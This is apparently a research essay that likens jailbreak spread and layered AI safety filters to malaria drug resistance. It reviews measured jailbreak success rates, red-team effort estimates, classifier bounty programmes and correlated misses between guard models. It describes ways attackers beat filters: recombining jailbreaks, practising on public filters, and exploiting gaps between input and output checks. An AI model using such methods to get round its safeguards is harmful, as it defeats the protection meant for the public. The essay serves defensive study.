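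Jailbreak prompts now in circulation may work less often than those from 2023. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected 198 distinct prompts from online communities between January and May 2025, 43% of them from Discord and 31% from Reddit. It tested each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts clearly succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The rates from 2023 were far higher, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because many of the alterations probably spoiled prompts that would otherwise have worked. The collection is also a single snapshot, so it can't show whether the prompts were changing.

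Gasmi and colleagues found that newer models weren't always safer. OpenAI's models did better over time, but Anthropic's latest did worse than their predecessors. Only 17% of the alterations worked more than 2% of the time on models from both companies. In 2023, by contrast, Shen and colleagues found five jailbreaks that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though both are OpenAI models.

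### What happened when OpenAI updated its model

Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5 to see how defences affected jailbreaks. The table shows the average share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families | Small families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 64% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 61% |
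| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 16% |

The first column is high because the questions include requests for legal or financial advice, which GPT-3.5 often answered. The November version had become much better at detecting jailbreaks but no stricter about forbidden questions in general, since the first column hardly changed. It even refused simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the old jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

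This update is the clearest case in the public data of a defence that could exert selection pressure. It stopped most jailbreaks, but three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time. Slightly altered copies of blocked prompts often worked too. The success rate of the best large-family prompt fell to 48%, but one altered version of it reached 86%. If users then dropped the blocked prompts and copied the ones that still worked, the result would look very like the spread of drug resistance. The data end in December, only weeks after the update, which is too soon to tell whether this happened.

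There is little sign that defences drove the turnover before November. The oldest and most widely spread family stopped circulating in October 2023. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's continued patching may have ended its use, but the June version had blocked few jailbreaks and the November version did not yet exist. OpenAI may have made other changes to ChatGPT in between. If it did not, users had probably just switched to other jailbreaks.

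Jailbreaks also got longer during the year, and the longest ones appeared in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updates. People may have been adding text to overcome new defences, but longer prompts did not succeed significantly more often.

### Is there an arms race?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) argues that jailbreaks have not escalated. The paper applies 12 measures of complexity, such as length, range of vocabulary and predictability, to 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even among participants in hacking events. In the one collection that covered a period long enough to show change, users' messages stayed about as complex and toxic as before, while the chatbot's answers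 became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way.

They conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication while defences keep improving. If that is right, users are not adapting much to the defences they meet, so there is little adaptation for the malaria comparison to explain.

However, Creo and colleagues' results are better evidence about toxic conversations than about jailbreaks, because the researchers count a conversation as a successful jailbreak whenever software rates both the user's text and the chatbot's reply as toxic. This measure includes a lot of crude or sexual conversation and misses politely worded requests for help with a weapon. Piet and colleagues had examined about 1,200 prompts from the same collection that drew toxic answers from a test model, and found only 54 universal jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues also attribute the fall in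 toxic answers to OpenAI's model updates, but the June version of GPT-3.5 was nearly as easy to jailbreak as the one before.

Their measures could also miss adaptation that changes an attack without making it more complex. A malaria parasite doesn't become more complex when a mutation lets it survive a drug, and a jailbreak needn't become more complex when an attacker rewords it.

Creo and colleagues do raise the possibility, which their data can't rule out, that researchers are the main source of really new and complex jailbreaks and that the balance could shift quickly if ordinary users started copying them. Researchers' attacks are therefore worth following separately.

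### The effort experts need

Tests of new models mostly use attacks that people have devised or selected for the purpose. For example, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 attacks from Anthropic's jailbreak bounty programme, government testers and academic papers. Such attacks may never circulate, since the people who find them often report them to the developer. These tests measure how hard it is to get past a defence, but not whether anyone outside the test is doing so.

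Newer models usually resist a fixed set of attacks better than older ones. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a retest of 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, in which success rates were generally lower on newer models. This may be partly because developers have had time to train their models against published methods. Some small models resisted better than large ones only because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions.

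A harder test lets experts look for new attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, and the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours mentioned earlier comes from two such tests. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tester of the first model only had to find and apply an attack that was already public, while the tester of the second, released six months later, had to invent one. Public attacks were apparently no longer enough, at least for the biological requests that AISI tested.

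The report does not name the two models, so they may come from different developers. They are also a poor guide to AI systems as a whole, because companies defend against biological misuse more heavily than almost anything else. Davies gives typical figures of 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones. AISI also found that more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, and that the difficulty depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into safeguards.

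Two results from 2026 add to this, and the table sets them beside the earlier ones.

| Tester | Model | Harmful requests tested | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unnamed earlier model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| AISI | Unnamed model, six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| FAR.AI | Grok 4.5 | Chemical, biological, cyber and others | $58 |
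| FAR.AI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | Under $300 |
| FAR.AI | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from The Decoder, which reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards after the test but that AISI could not verify the final version. The difference between six hours and seven is not evidence that progress has stalled, because the tests covered different kinds of request and presumably different safeguards.

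FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published its estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into components and used software to recombine them into a wide range of attacks, then ran several hundred thousand prompts. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The dollar figures estimate what an attacker with the same software would spend to find a universal attack.

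FAR.AI attributes the gap to investment in safeguards, since every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Some successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories, which anyone could find in about 15 minutes. Attackers can get much of what they need from existing attacks when a model is poorly defended, but have to develop something new when it is well defended.

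The $14,000 figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies to an unskilled attacker recombining a known set of techniques. FAR.AI deliberately left out some techniques, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. Also, if one person finds a jailbreak and shares it, others can use it without paying to find it themselves.

Developers can respond quickly when an attack matters enough. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak and returned the model to use by 1 July. A single attack therefore changed the defence within weeks, before any public evidence that it was spreading among users. Much of the recent history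 of jailbreaks may consist of similar exchanges between testers and developers, which leave few traces on forums.

### Data that would show selection

The competing explanations for changes in circulating jailbreaks predict different things, and a developer's records could tell them apart.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Selection by a filter | Attacks that the filter blocks lose ground to those it misses, but only on services that use the filter |
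| Refusal training | Attacks lose ground after a model update that stops them, and mainly on that model |
| Fashion | Some attacks replace others that work equally well |
| Discovery | New attacks appear at much the same pace whether or not the defences change |

The developer would need to know which exploit each attack used and whether each defence would have stopped it. It could then track the ratio of attackers using exploits that the filter misses to those using exploits that it blocks, just as malaria models track the ratio of resistant to sensitive parasites. Suppose this ratio rises from 1:9 to 1:1 in ten weeks. That is a ninefold increase, or about 25% a week. If the ratio grew by 20% a week over the same period on a similar service without the filter, the filter added only about 4% a week, and most of the change had another cause.

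Attackers would complicate the comparison in ways that parasites don't. Someone whose attack fails may retry it many times, so blocked attacks could look more common just after a filter goes live. Counting people instead of attempts would reduce this problem, although one person can open several accounts. If a developer applied the filter to a random half of its users, those who got past it could also tell the others how, and the two groups would soon use the same attacks. Switching the filter on at different times for separate products would probably work better.

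The records should also link each person's attempts over time. A new exploit can become common because more people copy it or because the same people abandon what they used before. Only the first resembles a resistant parasite spreading from patient to patient, and researchers can't tell the two apart from counts of how common each exploit is.

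## How does an attacker's adaptation differ from a parasite's evolution?

An attacker can look for a way past a filter on purpose, whereas a parasite survives a drug only if a chance mutation helps. Attackers can also pool their work and practise on models the defender doesn't control. These differences all favour the attacker, and they weaken the case for combining filters in particular. But the defender also benefits, because a filter is much quicker to change than a drug.

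### Chance mutations and deliberate search

Resistance mutations in malaria parasites arise spontaneously and probably independently of the drug in use, according to the review *Drug Development Strategies for Malaria*. Stadler, Maiga and colleagues (2023) tested this for one experimental drug in *Propensity of selecting mutant parasites for the antimalarial drug cabamiquine*. They gave the drug to parasites in laboratory cultures, in mice with human blood cells and in 22 infected volunteers, and counted how often resistant parasites grew back. They estimated that between one parasite in 7.5 million and one in 3.8 billion, depending on the setting, was already resistant when treatment began.

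They also modelled the alternative, that the mutations arose during treatment, and found it less likely whenever the drug cut parasite numbers at least fivefold per life cycle. With a fivefold cut each time, all the later generations total only a quarter of the parasites present at the start, so a new mutation has few chances to occur.

Most mutations that would help a parasite never spread. *Targeting malaria parasites inside mosquitoes* cites an estimate that at the peak of an infection, only one of more than 100 billion parasites will carry a new resistance mutation. Hastings, Hardy and colleagues (2020) write in *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* that a mutation with a 5% advantage still dies out by chance 90% to 99% of the time.

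Combination treatment relies on resistance mutations being rare. *Prospective strategies to delay the evolution of anti-malarial drug resistance* explains that the mutations for both drugs have to arise in the same parasite. *Defining the next generation of severe malaria treatment* puts random mutations at one to five per billion parasites. If resistance to each drug arose at the lower rate, only one in a million of even the largest infections would contain a parasite resistant to both.

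An attacker doesn't have to wait for such a coincidence. Someone whose prompt fails can think about why, change it and try again. Few attackers start from nothing, because bloggers keep lists of working jailbreaks, as Williams-King and colleagues note. They argue that a defender cannot stay ahead while new attacks take far less effort to develop than new defences.

The simple insecticide model gives an idea of how much deliberate search matters. Take the case that most favoured combination, where half of all attacks meet the filters and each filter stops 90% of ordinary attacks. Suppose that in every generation, here meaning one round of copying, attackers also rework a share *u* of the attacks that a filter can stop into ones that always pass it. If *a* is the advantage of a resistant attack, the ratio of resistant to sensitive attacks then changes each generation from *r* to

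(*ar* + *u*) / (1 − *u*)

| Attacks reworked to beat a filter, per generation | Generations, sequential | Generations, combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 243 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 52 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 25 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 6 |

Search shortens the life of both strategies, but it hurts the combination more. Of the 243 generations in the top row, 189 pass before even 1% of attacks can beat a given filter, and deliberate search removes most of that wait. The calculation ignores attacks that beat both filters. These would be common at the higher rates, and counting them would shorten the combination's life further. Nobody has measured the real rate, so the table shows only the direction of the effect.

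### Merging attacks

Malaria parasites mate inside the mosquito, which can separate resistance genes as well as bring them together. *"Sexual" Population Structure and Genetics of the Malaria Agent P. falciparum* argues that mating between unlike parasites dramatically slows resistance to drug combinations, because it breaks up the sets of genes that resistance requires. *Measurably recombining malaria parasites* points out that mating between identical parasites changes nothing. A mosquito that feeds on one person with one strain picks up only identical parasites, so the effect depends on how many people carry several strains. In the simulations by Tran and colleagues, about 12% of infected people carried several strains where malaria was fairly rare, and 22% did where it was common.

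A parasite with several resistance genes thus risks losing the combination in at least a tenth of transmissions. Two parasites that each resist one drug seldom meet in the same mosquito while they are rare. This suggests that mating mostly breaks up multiple resistance early on. But mating may also produce the first doubly resistant parasite sooner, and if the drugs give that parasite a large enough advantage, it will spread despite the losses. Tran and colleagues know of no result that settles which effect is larger in malaria. In general models, populations usually adapt fastest when genes recombine at an intermediate rate.

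Attackers get the benefits of recombination without the losses. Someone who merges two jailbreaks still has both originals, so a failed merger wastes only the time spent on it, and a successful one stays intact when others copy it. One person can also look up two rare attacks and combine them, so the pairing doesn't depend on chance. The automated attacker in *DARWIN* keeps a library of strategies, leaves out near-duplicates and applies up to three to the same prompt. With 200 strategies, there are about eight million possible sequences.

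Most of those sequences may be useless, because changing a working prompt can make it fail, as probably happened in Gasmi and colleagues' tests. Two tricks can also interfere with each other, much as a parasite can't have both variants of the *pfcrt* gene. Merging therefore doesn't guarantee an attack that beats two filters. But if such an attack is found, no process like mating will break it up.

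### When the refuge becomes a practice ground

South and Hastings cite a review that lists seven conditions under which combining insecticides works best. One is that part of the population remains untreated. This refuge dilutes resistance only if its sensitive insects mix back into the treated population and take up room that resistant insects would otherwise fill.

Models without filters do neither of these things well. Simple attacks still work against them, but that doesn't stop anyone from using a better attack on a filtered model. Some dilution might occur if people copied jailbreaks without knowing where they worked. For example, a newcomer could pick a popular prompt from a website, find that it fails on a filtered model, and give up. This would be less common if the website had votes and comments about which models a prompt works on.

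The share of the population that meets the filters, *x*, depends on how people choose which attacks to copy. If they copy attacks in proportion to the attacks' success on any model, unfiltered models count as a refuge and *x* is below 1. If they care only about the filtered model, perhaps because it is the most capable, successes elsewhere don't affect what they copy and *x* is effectively 1. In that case, as Madgwick and Kanitz found for insecticides, a second agent does not slow resistance to the first.

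The truth may be in between. Suppose half of all attempts go to unfiltered models, but a success there counts only a tenth as much when people decide what to copy. Exposure is then effectively 91%. If filters stop 90% of ordinary attacks and attackers don't search deliberately, the combination lasts 35 generations and sequential use lasts 24. With a full refuge, they last 243 and 69. Even a weak refuge keeps the combination ahead in this model, but most of the gain is lost.

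Attackers can also practise on other models. In *DARWIN*, a new strategy has to work against a local model before it joins the library. That model has had refusal training, so it isn't strictly a refuge, but the developer of the real target has no record of these attempts. If such practice helps, the untreated part of the population supplies resistant variants, rather than sensitive ones as in malaria. This would mean a higher rate of reworking in the table above.

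Practice helps an attacker more when its lessons carry over to the target. Someone who attacks an unfiltered model may learn how to get past refusal training, but learns nothing about a filter. Practice against a different filter can be more useful. *Peer Pressure* trained attackers against its own filters and also tested those attackers on WildGuard, a publicly released filter. As training went on, the share of prompts that succeeded despite WildGuard rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. Attackers may therefore learn more from practising on publicly available filters than on models with no filter.

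### How fast each side moves

Hastings and colleagues assume six malaria generations a year, or about two months each, though earlier work by the same group assumed five. They estimate that a resistant parasite usually has an advantage of between 2% and 12% per generation. If one parasite in 10,000 is resistant at the start, resistance would take more than 75 years to reach half the population at 2%, and 13 or 14 years at 12%.

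A jailbreak attempt takes seconds. In its comparison of attack methods, *DARWIN* allowed each one 60 attempts per request, whereas 60 malaria generations, at about two months each, take ten years. But an attempt isn't equivalent to a generation, because it changes only what one attacker knows, while a generation changes which parasites other people have. Jailbreaks take much longer to spread than to find. If the 23 days they took to reach websites in Shen and colleagues' data are roughly equivalent to a malaria generation, jailbreaks spread only two or three times as fast as parasites.

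The difference in the speed of defence is much larger. A new antimalarial takes many years to develop, even before countries begin to adopt it, while developers can retrain a filter every week. Developers can also read attacks in their own logs, including failed ones, while a malaria programme has to infer what is spreading from blood samples and treatment failures. A retrained filter could therefore be in place before a new jailbreak spreads from one platform to another. The malaria models include no equivalent, because each drug in them is fixed and only the way it is used varies.

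But a defender can know about an attack for a long time and still lack a good fix. Williams-King and colleagues describe a simple, widely known attack that overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. They think the underlying problem is that a language model receives instructions and user text in the same form, with no firm boundary between them. The defender's logs also don't record any practice that attackers do elsewhere.

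Designers of spam filters and malware detectors faced a similar arms race earlier. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first appeared in 2014) describes how designers respond to new attacks by retraining the classifier on them or adding features that can detect them. This cycle made both attacks and defences considerably more varied and sophisticated. Biggio and colleagues recommend that designers simulate likely attacks before they deploy a classifier. They expect this to delay each round of the race by making attackers work harder, but not to end it.

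They also point out that an attacker can tamper with data collected during use if a designer retrains a classifier on them. This risk has no counterpart in malaria, because a parasite cannot interfere with drug development. The weekly retraining that worked well for Piet and colleagues used the detector's own labels, and nobody in their data was trying to mislead it.

### Training attackers and defenders together

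Since defenders can change filters so quickly, they can also train them against simulated attacks before real attackers adapt. *DARWIN* starts with an existing filter, Qwen3Guard. In each round, an automated attacker looks for prompts that the current filter gets wrong, the filter trains on them, and the attacker adapts to the new version. The researchers disguise harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the filter doesn't learn to block anything that looks odd.

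The resulting filter caught 95.0% of harmful prompts, averaged over nine test sets. A filter trained on a fixed set of the same size, made by the most developed version of the attacker, caught 89.6%, so letting the two sides adapt to each other roughly halved the misses. The filter also generalized to kinds of attack left out of the training, where its miss rate fell from 54% at an early stage to 26%. When the attacker kept its first 50 strategies throughout, the miss rate on those attacks was 49%.

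The filter let through 80% of a test set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, but only 59% when the disguised harmless prompts were left out of its training. The filter trained without them caught more harmful prompts, but probably because it was more likely to block any prompt.

*Peer Pressure* uses populations of four attackers and four defenders, all variants of one model. Every 50 rounds, the weakest variant is replaced by a mutated copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. Most of the work concerns software security, where attackers hide flaws in code and defenders look for them. On unfamiliar programs, defenders trained against adapting attackers scored 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Defenders trained against an unchanging attacker scored 60.8%, hardly better than the 59.3% from ordinary training on examples. Both sides kept improving against their original opponents,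 but the attackers' success against the current defenders stayed roughly level.

The same method also produced a jailbreak filter. Attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time with no filter, 8.9% with WildGuard, 8.2% with a filter trained against a single adapting attacker, and 4.6% with this filter. The model refused 3.8% of safe prompts with this filter and 4.2% with WildGuard, so the lower attack success rate wasn't due to blocking more prompts of every kind.

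These experiments are good evidence that developers should train filters against attackers that keep changing, but weaker evidence about how long such a filter would keep working. The main results come from fixed sets of prompts, and an attacker who studied the finished filter might get past it more often. In *DARWIN*, newly developed attacks kept exposing weaknesses at every stage.

Drug developers can do a little of this. Stadler and colleagues bred resistant parasites to learn how resistance might arise before cabamiquine reaches patients. Mutations at 11 positions in the drug's target protein gave resistance, and six of those positions appeared in at least two of the three settings. Such tests can help developers choose a partner drug, but developers can't revise the drug itself every week.

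### Does selection still matter?

Selection can still occur when people search deliberately. Researchers who study cultural evolution, the way ideas and practices change as people pass them on, have argued about this for decades. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* distinguishes "guided variation", in which people change an idea themselves, from choosing among existing versions. Choosing resembles natural selection because it alters how common each version is without changing the versions themselves. Unlike guided variation, it also needs a variety of versions to choose from.

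Jailbreaks probably involve both guided variation and selection. Someone who reworks a blocked prompt uses guided variation, while someone who copies a working prompt from a forum helps select it, however it was invented. Very few of the people in Shen and colleagues' data kept producing jailbreaks. If most users only copy, selection may describe most jailbreak use even though a few people invent nearly all the prompts.

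In the formula above, reworking adds about *u* to the ratio of resistant to sensitive attacks in each generation, while selection adds about (*a* − 1)*r*. Copying therefore becomes the main source of new resistant attacks once *r* exceeds *u*/(*a* − 1). For two filters in combination, where *a* is 1.09, and a reworking rate of one in 1,000, this happens when about 1% of attacks can beat a given filter. Malaria theory should therefore be more useful for predicting how an attack spreads than for predicting how soon one appears. Unfortunately, a combination of drugs gains most of its time early, while resistance is still rare.

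Some researchers would reject even this limited use of the theory. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) argues that when people bias which variants arise, that bias explains the change, and selection does not. This would be right if every attacker reworked prompts alone, without copying others. But *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) suggests that cultural change may be as wasteful and laborious as biological evolution, despite its apparent direction. An attacker knows what a jailbreak should achieve but often not which wording will achieve it. Even the attacker in *DARWIN*, which learns from its failures, generates some candidates by mutation and crossover and must test them to find which work.

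*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* treats whether to call a cultural change "Darwinian" as a practical choice that depends on whether the description helps, because a broad enough definition can cover almost any cultural change. For jailbreaks, the description would help if we could predict which attacks people will be using a month later from which attacks a filter stops.

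We would still learn little from that about attacks that nobody shares. A resistant parasite in one patient is a minor problem for a malaria programme unless it spreads. A jailbreak that gives one person serious help with a biological weapon could do enormous harm even if nobody else uses it. *R2AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem with its own comparison between AI safety and the immune system. It argues that living things can tolerate individual failures, but that advanced AI must avoid catastrophic and irreversible errors. For requests as dangerous as help with a biological weapon, the time until the first attack succeeds matters far more than the time until half of all attacks do, and that first success depends almost entirely on how well attackers search.

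## Do layered filters protect one another as combined drugs do?

Layered filters protect one another, but usually by much less than you would expect from their separate miss rates. Some attacks get past several filters at once, and an attacker who can tell which filter blocked a request can work on them one at a time. Drug combinations lose protection in much the same ways, when parasites are cross-resistant or are exposed to the drugs separately.

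### Refusal training with two classifiers

The best documented combination protects Anthropic's Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two filters to a model that already had refusal training. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Both classifiers are language models trained mainly on artificial examples, which another model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics called a constitution.

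The researchers designed the filters to make up for each other's weaknesses. A model can sometimes give a harmful answer in a disguised form that the output classifier doesn't recognise, so they trained the input classifier to block requests for disguised answers. An attack that would have got past the output classifier then fails at the input classifier, as in redundant kill.

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bounty programme in which 183 of the 405 people invited took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Participants spent roughly 4,700 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,200 to 7,400) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers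 to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

The researchers then replayed a sample of these attacks with some of the layers removed.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low, probably because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that even an unprotected model no longer gave a harmful answer. Refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The input classifier stopped six in seven of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what remained. The output classifier clearly helped, but these figures don't include its miss rate when used alone, which is needed to work out how far its misses overlap with the input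 classifier's.

The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a model with these safeguards for a week. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. In the first five days nobody got through all eight questions. In the last two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, and an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying out the instructions.

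### When miss rates multiply

Suppose that two filters each miss 5% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.25%, or one attack in 400. In general, the share that gets past both is

p² + r p(1 − p)

where *p* is the share that each filter misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both filters miss exactly the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the version for filters with different miss rates. The figures in this table are illustrative, not measurements.

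| Correlation between misses | Both miss, if each misses 5% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about ten times as many attacks get past both as would if the misses were independent. The ratio is even higher for better filters. When each filter's miss rate *p* is small, *p*² is negligible and the share of attacks that gets past both is roughly *rp*, where *r* is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, cutting each filter's miss rate from 5% to 1% reduces the attacks that get past both by a factor of about seven, compared with 25 if the misses were independent.

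In the last row, the second filter adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about AI safety techniques in general and argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual circumstances to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

This correlation is the counterpart of cross-resistance. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would have a correlation of 0.5 if 2.6% of attacks always beat both filters and each filter independently missed 2.5% of the rest. Those remaining attacks would beat both filters about once in 1,600 tries. If people copy the attacks that work, the ones that always beat both filters will soon dominate, and far more than 2.6% of attacks will get through. A cross-resistant mutation had a similar effect in the insecticide model.

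### Do guard models miss the same attacks?

The available measurements suggest that the attacks different filters miss overlap, though far from completely. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 15 defences, alone and in combination, and measured how much each one reduced the success of five attacks that work well on unprotected models. The table shows how much of that success remained. The column for independent filters is the product of the separate figures, which is only a rough guide because each figure is an average over different attacks.

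| Filters | Success remaining, each alone | Together, if independent | Together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard and WildGuard, reading requests | 46%, 20% | 9% | 13% |
| The same two and a larger guard model | 46%, 20%, 30% | 3% | 6% |
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard, reading answers | 33%, 29% | 10% | 16% |
| The same two and GuardReasoner | 33%, 29%, 33% | 3% | 13% |

The formula for unequal filters gives correlations of about 0.2 and 0.3 for the two pairs in the table. The last row shows how quickly overlap can reduce the benefit of adding another layer. GuardReasoner alone removes two thirds of attack success, but adding it to the other two filters only lowers the remainder from 16% to 13%. The attacks in this test were not adapted to the filters, so a determined attacker might find more attacks that beat several filters at once.

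Buying filters from different companies may help less than it seems, because companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about models that write and check software, cites a study by Ron and colleagues in which combining different models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If so, the best filters could also have the most similar errors.

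However, overlap can have causes other than the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is easy to jailbreak. An automated attacker worked on each safeguard separately, using the same 100 harmful requests. Excluding the strongest safeguard, a guard model, the correlation between the requests that got past any two safeguards was between 0.49 and 0.65.

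Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for about 71% of the average correlation between safeguards. Even two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. In the same way, two drugs might fail in the same patients because those patients have weak immunity, even if no parasite is resistant to both.

Most of these safeguards also did very little. Out of 800 attack prompts, the guard model blocked 786, while two of the others blocked none. The results of those two are perfectly correlated because both let every prompt through. A filter, like a partner drug, has to be effective itself before it can protect another. Even the guard model's effectiveness depended on the attack. It cut the first attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, got past it 19% of the time with a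 thirtieth as many attempts as the first.

When the attacker faced the other six safeguards together, it succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated 47% from the separate tests by counting the requests on which every safeguard failed. They attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards.

Random variation in whether the attack succeeds may explain much of the difference. An attack that succeeds 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs, succeeds in both of two runs only 67% of the time, even with no safeguards. For three of the four pairs of safeguards tested, the estimate from separate tests was between 65% and 67%, while the measured rate was 72% to 76%. Whatever the cause, combining the results of separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was, so a developer has to attack the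 whole stack to find out how well it works.

### Fewer filters that see more

Anthropic's next system reduced blind spots without adding more classifiers of the same kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attacks on the earlier design exploited the separation between its filters. Because the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, both could pass an exchange that was harmful as a whole.

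The researchers replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then developed two versions that need less computation and tested all of them in bounty programmes. In the table, a vulnerability is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts | Vulnerabilities found | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
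|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage screening with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

One filter that checked the whole exchange seems to have done better than two that each checked half of it, but the counts are small. At the earlier design's rate, 226,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the earlier rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the improvement may come from model size, because the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the earlier design did.

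Two-stage screening uses two classifiers but does not combine them the way drugs are combined. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends the most suspicious tenth to a stronger one, and only the stronger one can block anything. An attack therefore succeeds if it gets past either classifier. If each independently missed 5% of attacks, 9.75% would get through, almost twice as many as with one classifier. Overlap between their misses would help here, lowering that figure to 7.4% at a correlation of 0.5.

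Anthropic limits this weakness by setting the first classifier to flag nearly all known attacks. This is possible because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of being refused immediately. The second stage therefore mainly reduces computation and mistaken refusals rather than adding protection.

The final system does combine two kinds of evidence. Its first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's own internal activity. This adds almost no computation because the model produces that activity anyway. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, an external classifier scores it too, and the system decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. Averaging can stop an attack that gets moderately suspicious scores from both, even if neither score would be high enough for a separate filter to block it.

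Cunningham and colleagues tested the idea on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with an external classifier's. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers. The researchers set every system to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of conversations, so the benefit of combining different evidence didn't come from refusing more.

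Alotaibi and Ahmed had much worse results with probes. The better of their probes blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the prompts the attacker had adapted to it. Anthropic's probe had more information, since it read every layer of the model and followed the answer as well as the request. The best evidence for it is the bounty programme against the finished system, where participants spent about 1,700 hours and found one vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. One may still exist, since participants in the bounty on the two-stage system also found none, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

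Attacks that get past the filters can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks of the kind that had beaten the earlier design and measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered graduate-level science questions under each. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. If every extra filter forces attackers to distort their requests further, layers could reduce harm even when an attack gets through. The difference between the two scores suggests, though, that attackers who keep looking will find methods that reduce accuracy less.

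### What a refusal reveals

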